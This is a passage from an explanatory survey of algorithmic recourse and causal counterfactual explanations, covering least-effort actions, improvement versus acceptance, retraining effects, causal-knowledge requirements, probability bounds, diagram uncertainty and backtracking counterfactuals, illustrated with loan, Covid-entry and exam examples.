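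The applicant's circumstances also have to stay the same. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* gives the example of a student who fails a calculus exam with five correct answers out of ten. Knowing that she would have passed with A for question 3 and B for question 6 won't help her in next week's exam, but revising derivatives and integrals might. Plečko and colleagues add that a student's ability may carry over to a second attempt while her sleep and stress levels change. A structural counterfactual keeps all of these fixed, so even a correct one may not predict her next result. Similarly, if our applicant's rent goes up by 0.1 before she reapplies, a raise that would have been just enough will now be too small.

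### Why advice that works can still ask too much

Side effects can also help. Karimi and colleagues describe a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and requires a total of $225,000. Her total is $200,000, so if she changed only one feature, she would need a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

But suppose people in her position save 30% of their salary. Each extra dollar of salary then adds $1 to the total directly and $1.50 through savings. A raise of $10,000 is enough, because it brings her salary to $85,000 and her balance to $28,000. If she had followed the advice to earn $25,000 more, she would still have got the loan, but the raise would have been two and a half times as large as necessary.

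Karimi and colleagues therefore propose searching for the action that requires the least effort, rather than for the nearest file. They prove that this action never requires more effort than a successful one taken from a counterfactual explanation. This is true almost by definition, since both actions belong to the same set and the method picks the one requiring the least effort.

A 2020 study used German credit data to compare actions taken from counterfactual explanations with the actions that required the least effort. It defined effort as the change in each feature acted on, divided by that feature's range. A classifier had labelled a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. His nearest counterfactual differed only in age, so he would have had to wait until he was 38. The action requiring the least effort was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which in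 the study's causal model also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. This took 42% less effort than waiting until he was 38. Across 50 people with unfavourable results, actions taken from counterfactual explanations required on average 39% more effort than the least-effort actions for a logistic regression classifier, and 65% more for a decision tree.

These figures show how much the advice changes if the causal model is right. Real applicants might not save that much effort, because the researchers estimated the model's equations by linear regression and used the same model to judge both kinds of advice.

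*Towards Realistic Models of Change* compares the two searches to a mountaineer looking for shelter. The nearest refuge in a straight line may be across a ravine, but a mountaineer with a map can find the one that is quickest to reach. The thesis calls the first kind of answer a contrastive explanation and the second a consequential recommendation. The effort a recommendation requires depends only on what the person does, not on what follows from it, so someone who changes jobs doesn't have to make a separate effort to receive the higher salary.

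According to the thesis, the two searches are equivalent when no feature affects another. Only one set of changes then leads to each file, so choosing the file also determines the action. The equivalence also requires the distance between files to measure effort, which distances based on other people's data usually don't.

### Acceptance and improvement

Even a perfect prediction of the applicant's new file shows only whether the lender will accept her, but the lender also wants to know whether she will repay. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) calls changing the classifier's answer "acceptance" and changing the true outcome "improvement", and an action can achieve one without the other.

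In one example, a hospital uses a classifier to decide which visitors without a recent Covid test may enter, based on whether they are vaccinated and whether they have symptoms. The data come from an invented model in which vaccination makes infection less likely and infection causes symptoms. The trained classifier admits everyone without symptoms and nobody with them. A visitor with a cough can therefore get in by taking cough drops, but the drops don't cure the infection. About 95% of visitors with symptoms are infected, so the classifier is correct for about 95% of them when it turns them away. If they hide their symptoms, it lets them in and is correct for only about 5%.

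Reading the boundary one feature at a time also misses vaccination, which would usually have prevented the disease, and recommends treating only the symptoms. If an analyst changes only the vaccination entry in the file of an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms, the classifier still refuses entry. But according to the model's equations, more than 99% of these visitors would have had neither the infection nor the symptoms if they had been vaccinated, so the classifier would have admitted them.

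Karimi and colleagues' causal method would also recommend hiding the symptoms, because König and colleagues give that a cost of 0.1 and vaccination a cost of 0.5. The method accounts for how features affect one another, but it still aims to change the classifier's answer. A method that aims to improve the true outcome needs a causal model that includes that outcome as well as the features.

König and colleagues' own method looks for the action that takes the least effort while giving the person a chosen probability of a good outcome, so it recommends changing only the causes of that outcome. They tested it in four simulated settings, because researchers can compare what would have happened to the same person under each kind of advice only in a simulation. The table gives the share of people who improved after following the advice. Both causal methods had a target of 95%, one for acceptance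 and the other for improvement.

| Setting | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes of the outcome | 41% | 49% | 95% |
| Three features, one an effect of the outcome | 17% | 23% | 96% |
| Programming skill | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Covid infection | 0% | 0% | 95% |

With all three methods, the original classifier accepted at least 95% of the people who followed the advice. In the programming example, the advice from counterfactual explanations and causal recourse was to improve a GitHub profile, for instance by adding more commits (recorded changes to code). The advice from improvement-focused recourse was to get a degree or more experience, which was rated as about a hundred times as much effort as the advice from causal recourse. The researchers chose the effort values behind that ratio themselves, but becoming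 qualified usually does take more effort than appearing qualified.

The first row is the most favourable case for counterfactual explanations, because every feature is a cause of the outcome and nobody can game the classifier. König and colleagues prove that, in such cases, an ideal classifier's average score among similar people who take the action equals the share of them who have a good outcome. The proof assumes that no unmeasured factor affects two of the variables and that the new files resemble ones already in the data. Under these conditions, a change that raises the score makes a good outcome more likely, and to that extent the boundary can be read causally.

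However, these classifiers accepted anyone with a score above 50%, so people who barely crossed the boundary had roughly an even chance of a good outcome. A person who wants better odds has to aim for a higher score. König and colleagues show that, at the 50% threshold, an action with a 95% chance of improvement has at least a 90% chance of acceptance.

In the lender example, careful customers always keep a surplus and repay their debts. This example fails the condition about unmeasured factors, because carefulness is unmeasured and affects both the surplus and repayment.

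König and colleagues argue that a lender should recommend only actions that lead to improvement. An applicant could object that she only wants a loan, and that taking an easier route to it is her own business. They answer that a lender that promises to accept people who game its classifier commits itself to wrong decisions, and that if it makes no promise, those people may waste their effort. This is a good argument about what lenders should recommend, but, as König and colleagues accept, it doesn't show that gaming is always wrong. For example, about 5% of the visitors with symptoms have no infection, and when they take cough drops they correct the classifier's mistake.

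*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) says that without a causal model, counterfactual explanations are useful mainly for auditing and debugging decision systems, tasks that require only claims about the classifier.

### When many people follow the same advice

Lenders retrain their classifiers, and a new classifier may reject applicants who made changes that would have satisfied the old one. König and colleagues retrained their classifiers on the same kind of data and found that the new versions accepted between 60% and 100% of people who had followed counterfactual explanations, depending on the setting. For improvement-focused recourse with the 95% target, the figure was between 95% and 99%. They conclude that actions aimed only at acceptance are unlikely to still lead to acceptance after retraining. This is too strong, since most of those actions did.

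Those classifiers had not learned from anyone who had followed the advice. In the Covid example, König and colleagues also retrained the classifier on equal numbers of people from before and after the advice was followed. Cough drops had made symptoms a poor guide to infection, so the new classifier refused all unvaccinated visitors, with or without symptoms. Only about 13% of the people who had hidden their symptoms were vaccinated and could still get in, based on the example's probabilities.

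König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) prove in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that, if no hidden factors link the variables, people following advice can cause a retrained classifier to reject them in only two ways. The advice can change an effect of the outcome, as cough drops do, or an effect of the outcome can influence who receives the advice or what it says.

The second can undermine even good advice. In one of their examples, an employer accepts anyone with a degree because 55% of them are qualified. It refuses people who have neither a degree nor much GitHub activity, and who tend to be less able to work independently. If all the people it refused get degrees, only 18% of them will be qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the retraining data, the share of qualified people among all degree holders falls to about 43%, so the new classifier refuses everyone with a degree.

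This problem did not appear in their experiments, which used five kinds of simulated data and a model of college admissions based on real data. Retrained classifiers accepted people who had followed improvement-focused advice as often as the original classifiers did. Among people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, acceptance in the college example fell by nearly 80% after retraining. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the experiments show how badly such advice can fail, not how often lenders would give it.

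A lender could also account for people's reactions when choosing its classifier. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) train a scoring model, simulate how people would respond to its advice, retrain it on the simulated results, and repeat until the model stops changing. The simulation includes each action's side effects and its effect on the true outcome. In one test, nobody could act on their savings directly, but savings still changed substantially because people acted on other features that affect savings.

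After people had responded, the resulting models fitted their outcomes better than a model trained without considering those responses, both on largely simulated loan data and on credit-card data from Taiwan. The advantage grew as the responses became stronger. With strong responses, however, full retraining never settled on a stable model for the loan data, although adjusting the model in small steps made steadier progress. The method also requires a causal model of how the features affect one another and the outcome, and Avasarala and colleagues assume this model is already available.

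## How much causal knowledge each reading needs

Most researchers who develop causal advice, including Avasarala and colleagues, assume that a causal model is already available. Lenders rarely have one, and how much causal knowledge they need depends on what they want to claim. The sentence "with an income of 1.5, you would have got the loan" can express several claims. In this table, each claim needs more causal knowledge than the one above it.

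| Claim | What the lender needs |
|---|---|
| The classifier would accept her file if the income entry were 1.5 | Access to the classifier |
| If people like her received an income of 1.5, a certain share would get the loan | A causal diagram and data on the right features, or an experiment |
| She herself would have got the loan if she had earned 1.5 | The equations and her background factors, or strong assumptions about them |
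| She will get the loan if she earns 1.5 when she reapplies | All of that, plus knowledge of how her circumstances will change |

If the claim is about repayment instead of acceptance, the causal model must also include whatever makes people repay.

### Average effects in a group

A lender could measure the average effect of higher incomes by giving raises to randomly chosen people. Without such an experiment, it needs a causal diagram to work out which features to adjust for.

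Zhao and Hastie studied when a fitted model can supply the answer. They use partial dependence plots, which *Causality Learning* (2020) defines. To calculate one point on a plot, an analyst gives one feature the same value in every file, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's outputs. The clerk who entered an income of 1.5 in every applicant's file calculated such a point and found that 69% would get the loan.

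*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) cites Zhao and Hastie's result that the plot estimates a causal effect if the other features satisfy the "back-door criterion". The survey *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* gives the criterion's two conditions. The feature of interest must not affect any of the other features. The other features must also block every path between the feature of interest and the outcome that begins with an arrow *into* the feature of interest, such as income ← spending → decision.

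The loan applicants meet the criterion if spending drives income, because spending then blocks the only back-door path. In that case, 69% is also the share who would get the loan after a real change in income. If income drives spending, the first condition fails and the true share is 58%, but the plot still has a causal meaning. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, which are the effects of changing one feature while the others keep the values they would have had anyway. A plot of the total effect, including the rise in spending, requires a causal model of the features.

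Drawing a separate curve for each person doesn't remove this requirement. Our applicant's curve would show her getting the loan at an income of 1.5, but if each extra unit of income raises her spending by 0.2, she needs 1.625.

A causal claim about repayment also requires a model that predicts repayment well and features that capture the common causes of income and repayment. In the earlier example, careful customers keep a surplus and repay, but the lender has no record of who is careful. Someone who read the plot causally would therefore wrongly conclude that giving careless customers more money makes them repay.

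### Why averages do not settle individual cases

Even perfect knowledge of average effects can leave an individual's result completely undetermined. Plečko and colleagues prove this with two models that have the same causal diagram. As an illustration, let *X* be 1 if a person takes a budgeting course and 0 otherwise, and let *W* be their score on a lender's test. The lender accepts scores of at least 1. A background factor *U*, with a standard normal distribution, also affects the score.

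- *Equal gains.* *W* = *X* + *U*, so the course adds 1 to everybody's score.
- *Reversal.* *W* = *X* + *U* for people who don't take the course, and *W* = *X* − *U* for people who do. Those who would have scored highest without the course score lowest with it.

Because *U* is symmetric around zero, 1 + *U* and 1 − *U* have the same distribution. The two models therefore predict the same distribution of scores among people who choose the course, among people who don't, and in any experiment that assigns the course at random.

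| | Equal gains | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted without the course | 16% | 16% |
| Share accepted with the course | 50% | 50% |
| Share accepted only if they take it | 34% | 50% |
| Share accepted only if they don't | 0% | 16% |
| Someone who scores 0.5 without it | Would score 1.5, accepted | Would score 0.5, refused |

The person in the last row has a *U* of 0.5 in both models. Taking the course gets them accepted in one model and doesn't change their score in the other. The lender knows its own rule exactly, so learning more about the classifier wouldn't help it tell which model is right. An ordinary experiment can't help either, because it measures each person's score with the course or without it, never both.

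A complete reversal is probably far-fetched for a budgeting course, but a lender that rules it out is relying on what it knows about such courses, not on the data.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, 2020) use a similar pair of models to conclude that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee its result without knowing the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data. But if spending affects no other feature, the applicant can cut it by 0.5 and be sure of the loan, and the lender needs only the causal diagram to know this.

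### Which facts about a person to keep

Plečko and colleagues use another example to show that reasoning about interventions can go wrong when applied to an individual. Suppose that a lender looks at four yes-or-no features and accepts anyone with at least three of them (the labels are added here for illustration):

- a job, which half of all people have;
- a home of their own, which half of all people have;
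- a workplace pension, which comes with half of all jobs;
- insurance, which every homeowner has, along with half of everyone else.

An applicant with none of these is advised to find a job and buy insurance. That would give her only two features, so the job would also need to come with a pension.

To calculate her chances by intervention, an analyst might imagine giving everyone a job and insurance, then look only at people who, like her, have no home or pension. They all have exactly two features, so the probability of success is 0. But in this imagined population, people without a pension have jobs that don't offer one, whereas the applicant has no pension because she has no job. A structural counterfactual accounts for this difference. Her file contains no evidence about whether her new job would come with a pension, so her probability of success is 1/2.

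Plečko and colleagues conclude that advice requires some form of counterfactual reasoning. The example doesn't quite show this, because the analyst's mistake was to hold fixed a feature that the action could change. If the analyst had selected people only by home ownership, which the action can't affect, the calculation by intervention would also have given 1/2. A causal diagram is enough to avoid this mistake, but the analyst must then ignore some of the information in the applicant's file, such as the score of 0.5 in the budgeting example.

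### When circumstances change before a second attempt

Plečko and colleagues' example of a student resitting an exam shows how much changing circumstances can matter. Her score is twice her ability, minus her stress, plus her sleep, plus 1 if she attends office hours, and she needs at least 1 to pass. Ability, stress and sleep each follow a standard normal distribution. On her first attempt they were 1, 1 and −1 and she hadn't attended office hours, so she scored 0 and failed.

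If she attends office hours before the resit, her chance of passing depends on what stays the same and what the analyst knows.

| Assumption | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Ability, stress and sleep all stay the same | 100% |
| Her ability is known and stays the same, but stress and sleep vary afresh | 92% |
| Only her first score is known; ability stays the same, and stress and sleep vary afresh | 50% |
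| The same, but students are typically more stressed and sleep less before a resit | 14% |

Plečko and colleagues give 76% for the second row, but they count her ability only once in their calculation and twice in their formula. The last figure follows from their alternative assumption that average stress rises by 1 and average sleep falls by 1. Only the first row is a structural counterfactual, and it is a poor forecast if any of the other assumptions is closer to the truth.

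They call the situation in the middle two rows "post-recourse stability". The lasting part of a person's background stays the same, and the rest varies as it did before. Past data then show how people in general would do after the action, but not how closely each person's second result would follow their first. An analyst can try different strengths for this relationship and report how much the answer changes.

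The analyst could also collect what Plečko and colleagues call recourse data, records of the same people before and after they act, to learn things that ordinary experiments can't show. If background factors barely changed between attempts, people who took the budgeting course would all gain about 1 under equal gains, whereas under reversal some would gain much more and others would lose. In tests on partly simulated credit data, 500 such records could show that second results didn't follow first results in the way the analyst had assumed. However, lenders would have these records only for people they had refused, since nobody else needs to reapply.

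### Assumptions that replace the missing equations

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues offer two ways to give advice when the causal diagram is known but the equations are not. Both assume that no unmeasured factor affects more than one feature.

One option is to assume "additive noise", meaning that each feature equals some function of its causes plus a background factor. This assumption excludes reversal in the budgeting example. It also lets an analyst calculate a person's background factor by subtraction. The loan applicant's is 0.3, her spending of 0.5 minus the predicted 0.2. The function remains uncertain, so Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues average over many functions that fit the data. They recommend an action only if its expected score exceeds the threshold by a safety margin, which is larger when the result is less certain.

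The other way gives advice for a group, so it doesn't need assumptions about the form of the equations. It estimates how everyone who shares the features that the action can't affect would do, on average, if they took the action. This is the correct version of the calculation in the pension example.

In the loan model, the applicant needs a raise of 0.625 when each extra unit of income increases spending by 0.2. A lender that knew only the group's results would find that 62% of people would get the loan at her new income of 1.625. To reach 95%, it would have to recommend an income of about 3.3, which is more than three times the raise she needs. Most of the difference comes from ignoring her current spending, which is informative about her but would change with a raise.

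Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulated loan problem with seven features. The table shows the percentage of recommended actions that worked under the true equations.

| Method | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best guess, linear equations | 19% | 80% | 94% |
| Single best guess, flexible equations | 41% | 87% | 92% |
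| Many additive-noise equations, with a safety margin | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Group-level advice, with a safety margin | 94% | 95% | 100% |

For logistic regression, the additive-noise advice required about 14% more effort than advice based on the true equations, and the group-level advice required about 50% more. In a smaller simulation where the additive-noise assumption was false, the group-level method succeeded every time and the additive-noise method succeeded 95% of the time.

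The comparison favors the newer methods more than it appears to. The single-guess methods aimed for the threshold itself, where any small error leads to refusal, so some of the newer methods' improvement probably comes from their safety margin. Every method also started with the correct causal diagram.

The approach that suits a lender also depends on what the background factors represent. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest individual advice if these factors are mostly lasting facts about the person, and group-level advice if they may change between applications. A lender can use different approaches for different features.

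### Probabilities and bounds

A lender could also report how likely an action is to work, or a range for that probability. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) defines two such probabilities. The sufficiency score is the probability that a person with a bad result would have had a good one if a feature had a different value. The necessity score is the probability that a person with a good result would have had a bad one if a feature had a different value. In the paper's example, Maeve would have had a 28% chance of approval if her loan had been for furniture, and Irrfan would have had a 53% chance of refusal if his credit history had been worse.

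These scores include indirect effects, so a feature that the classifier never receives can still score high if it affects features that the classifier does receive. A score can therefore differ from the effect an analyst would find by changing only that feature's value in the data.

Galhotra and colleagues prove that if a causal diagram and past data reveal the average effects of an intervention, they also set upper and lower bounds on both scores. For the budgeting course, with people assigned at random, the bounds are:

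- between 41% and 59% of people refused without the course would have been accepted with it;
- between 68% and 100% of people accepted with the course would have been refused without it.

The equal-gains model gives the lowest value in both ranges and the reversal model gives the highest, so no analysis of these data could narrow either range. These ranges apply only to groups. For someone known to have scored 0.5 without the course, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

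If the lender assumes that taking the course never turns an acceptance into a refusal, the ranges shrink to their lowest values, 41% and 68%. Galhotra and colleagues call this assumption monotonicity. It covers all of an action's effects, not just the classifier's rule. Under the loan rule, a higher income always counts in an applicant's favour, but a raise can still lead to a refusal if the applicant's spending rises by more than their income.

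In simulations, their estimates stayed within 5% of the true scores when fewer than a quarter of the people accepted at the lower feature value would have been refused at the higher one. Under reversal, the course would cause everyone accepted at the lower value to be refused, and the estimated sufficiency score would be 41% instead of the true 59%. They also generated advice for 1,000 simulated people with a target of a 90% chance of success, and every recommendation met the target with the least possible effort.

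### When the causal diagram is uncertain

All of these methods need a causal diagram, which the data may not determine. In the two models of the loan applicants, the applicant gets the loan by cutting her spending by 0.5 only if income drives spending, and by earning 0.5 more only if spending drives income. But either change works in both models if it is 25% larger, at 0.625, so she doesn't need to know the direction of the arrow.

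Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, search for actions of this kind. They start with a set of diagrams that imply the same pattern of dependence in the data, and fit equations to each. Their stricter method selects the action that takes the least effort among those that succeed under every diagram. A relaxed version requires the action to succeed under only a chosen share of the diagrams, such as 80%.

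The relaxed version finds actions for more people, but those actions can be much less reliable. In a simulation with 20 features and 20 possible diagrams, the strict version found an action for 341 of 1,000 people, and 251 of those actions worked. The relaxed version found one for 436 people, but only 184 worked. All 436 actions had passed a fresh check against the fitted models. An action could pass even if it failed under four of the 20 equally weighted diagrams, and the true diagram could be one of those four.

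Li and colleagues found a different pattern in a simulated loan problem. If applicants could change their savings directly, the strict method produced advice for more than 90% of them. If they couldn't, it produced advice for only 20% with four possible diagrams and 2% with eight. With eight diagrams, relaxing the requirement to half of the diagrams raised this share to about 20%, and more people succeeded overall. So the value of relaxing the requirement depends on both which actions people can take and how many diagrams remain.

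These results assume that the set includes the true diagram and that no unmeasured factor affects several features. An action that works under every diagram in the set may still fail if the true diagram is not in the set. The number of diagrams can also grow exponentially with the number of arrows whose direction is unknown.

### Tracing a contrast back to different circumstances

So far, "had her income been higher" has meant that something raised her income from outside. It can also mean that her circumstances had been different all along, perhaps because she had trained for another profession. Philosophers call this second kind of statement a backtracking counterfactual, because it traces a difference back to earlier conditions.

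In a deterministic world, an event could have turned out differently only if the laws or the background conditions had been different. An interventional counterfactual changes the laws, by replacing an equation with a constant, and keeps the background conditions. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and changes the background conditions. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives the second kind a precise meaning in structural causal models. It presents the two kinds as suited to different tasks and cites psychological studies in which people switch between them depending on the context.

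In their example, *X* equals its own background factor, *Y* is *X* plus a background factor, and *Z* is the sum of *X*, *Y* and a background factor. The observed values are *X* = 1, *Y* = 2 and *Z* = 2. The table shows what *X* and *Z* would have been if *Y* had been 3.

| How *Y* comes to be 3 | *X* | *Z* |
|---|---|---|
| An intervention sets *Y* to 3 | 1 | 3 |
| The background factor of *Y* was higher | 1 | 3 |
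| The background factor of *X* was higher | 2 | 4 |
| Both factors were higher by 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Intervention gives a single answer, but backtracking gives infinitely many because the change can be split between the two background factors in any way. Choosing among these answers requires judging which alternative circumstances are most similar to the actual ones, or most plausible.

Backtracking fits the question "why was I refused rather than accepted?" better than intervening on the decision does. If someone overrode the lender's program and granted the loan, the applicant's income and spending would stay the same, and she would learn nothing about why she was refused. Backtracking keeps the lender's rule unchanged and looks for circumstances in which it would have accepted her. A search for counterfactual explanations also works backwards from the desired decision, but it usually changes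 the features rather than the circumstances behind them.

*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) presents a practical method for computing backtracking counterfactuals in high-dimensional data, and reports that existing methods for counterfactual explanation are a special case of it. The loan example shows how the two approaches can give the same result. Suppose each extra unit of income raises spending by α, and we look for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that gets the applicant accepted.

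| α | Nearest accepted file, changing features | File from the nearest accepted background factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.25, 0.25) | (1.25, 0.25) |
| 0.2 | (1.25, 0.25) | (1.24, 0.24) |
| 0.6 | (1.25, 0.25) | (1.17, 0.17) |

When α is zero, each feature equals its own background factor, so both searches find the same file. This is the earlier assumption that features can be manipulated independently. As α grows, better earning circumstances help her less, because she spends part of the extra income. The nearest alternative therefore relies more on circumstances that would have kept her spending low.

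### Restricting which circumstances may change

An explanation that can change any background factor may include differences irrelevant to the contrast. In the example with *X*, *Y* and *Z*, the background factor of *Z* could change too, although that can't help *Y* reach 3. To prevent this, de Aguas and Jullum (2026) propose in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* that the analyst first choose which factors may change. They call this choice the scope.

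For the loan applicant with an α of 0.2, a scope containing only the factor behind her income gives the file (1.625, 0.625). An intervention that made the smallest sufficient raise would produce the same file, because nothing else in the model affects income. A scope containing only the factor behind her spending gives (1, 0). If the scope is too narrow, there may be no explanation. For example, *Y* can't become 3 if only the background factor of *Z* may change.

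Other features can still change when the scope is restricted. De Aguas and Jullum trained a classifier on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and allowed only the factor behind education to change. In the alternative worlds where the prediction became favourable, the average probability was 99.6% that education was higher, 77% that working hours were higher, and 63% that occupation was different. Working hours and occupation could change because education affected both in their causal model.

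The analyst also has to specify how similar the alternative circumstances should be to the real ones, and observational data can't determine this. When de Aguas and Jullum allowed only the education factor to change and made its new value independent of the old one, people with unfavourable predictions had an average 7.6% chance of getting a favourable one. When they required the two values to be very similar, the average chance fell to 3.2%. Without any assumption about how the real and alternative worlds match up, the probability they wanted to estimate could be anything from 0 to 1 in 16 of 18 cases. Adding the share of people who had an unfavourable prediction in the real world and a favourable one in the alternative world reduced the typical range to about 12 percentage points.

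A classifier's decision depends only on its input features. De Aguas and Jullum show that an explanation of this kind can therefore be restated as an equivalent rule for changing the features directly, without mentioning background factors. The causal model is still needed to judge how plausible each changed file is, but not to determine whether the classifier would accept it. The rule can serve as advice only if people can also make all the changes together.

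### Whether backtracking avoids the need for a causal model

An ordinary counterfactual explanation needs no causal model, but reading it causally through backtracking requires causal assumptions. The explanation is a special case of backtracking only if no feature affects another, or if some other causal assumption makes changing the features equivalent to changing the background factors. The classifier can't show whether either is true.

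The two models of the loan applicants again produce different results, although they fit the same data. If only the factor behind her income may change, the nearest accepted file is (1.625, 0.625) in the model where income affects spending and (1.5, 0.5) in the model where spending affects income.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) defines backtracking without equations, in the tradition of David Lewis, who evaluated counterfactuals by looking at the closest possible worlds. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's arrives. If Billy hadn't thrown, Suzy's rock would still have broken the bottle, so by this simple test his throw made no difference. But suppose the closest world in which Billy doesn't throw is one where Suzy doesn't throw either. Then the bottle stays whole, and Billy's throw counts as a cause of its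 breaking.

This approach replaces the equations with a ranking of worlds by closeness, and the choice of ranking affects what counts as a cause. For the loan applicant, someone would have to decide whether, in the closest world where she earns more, her spending stays the same or rises too.
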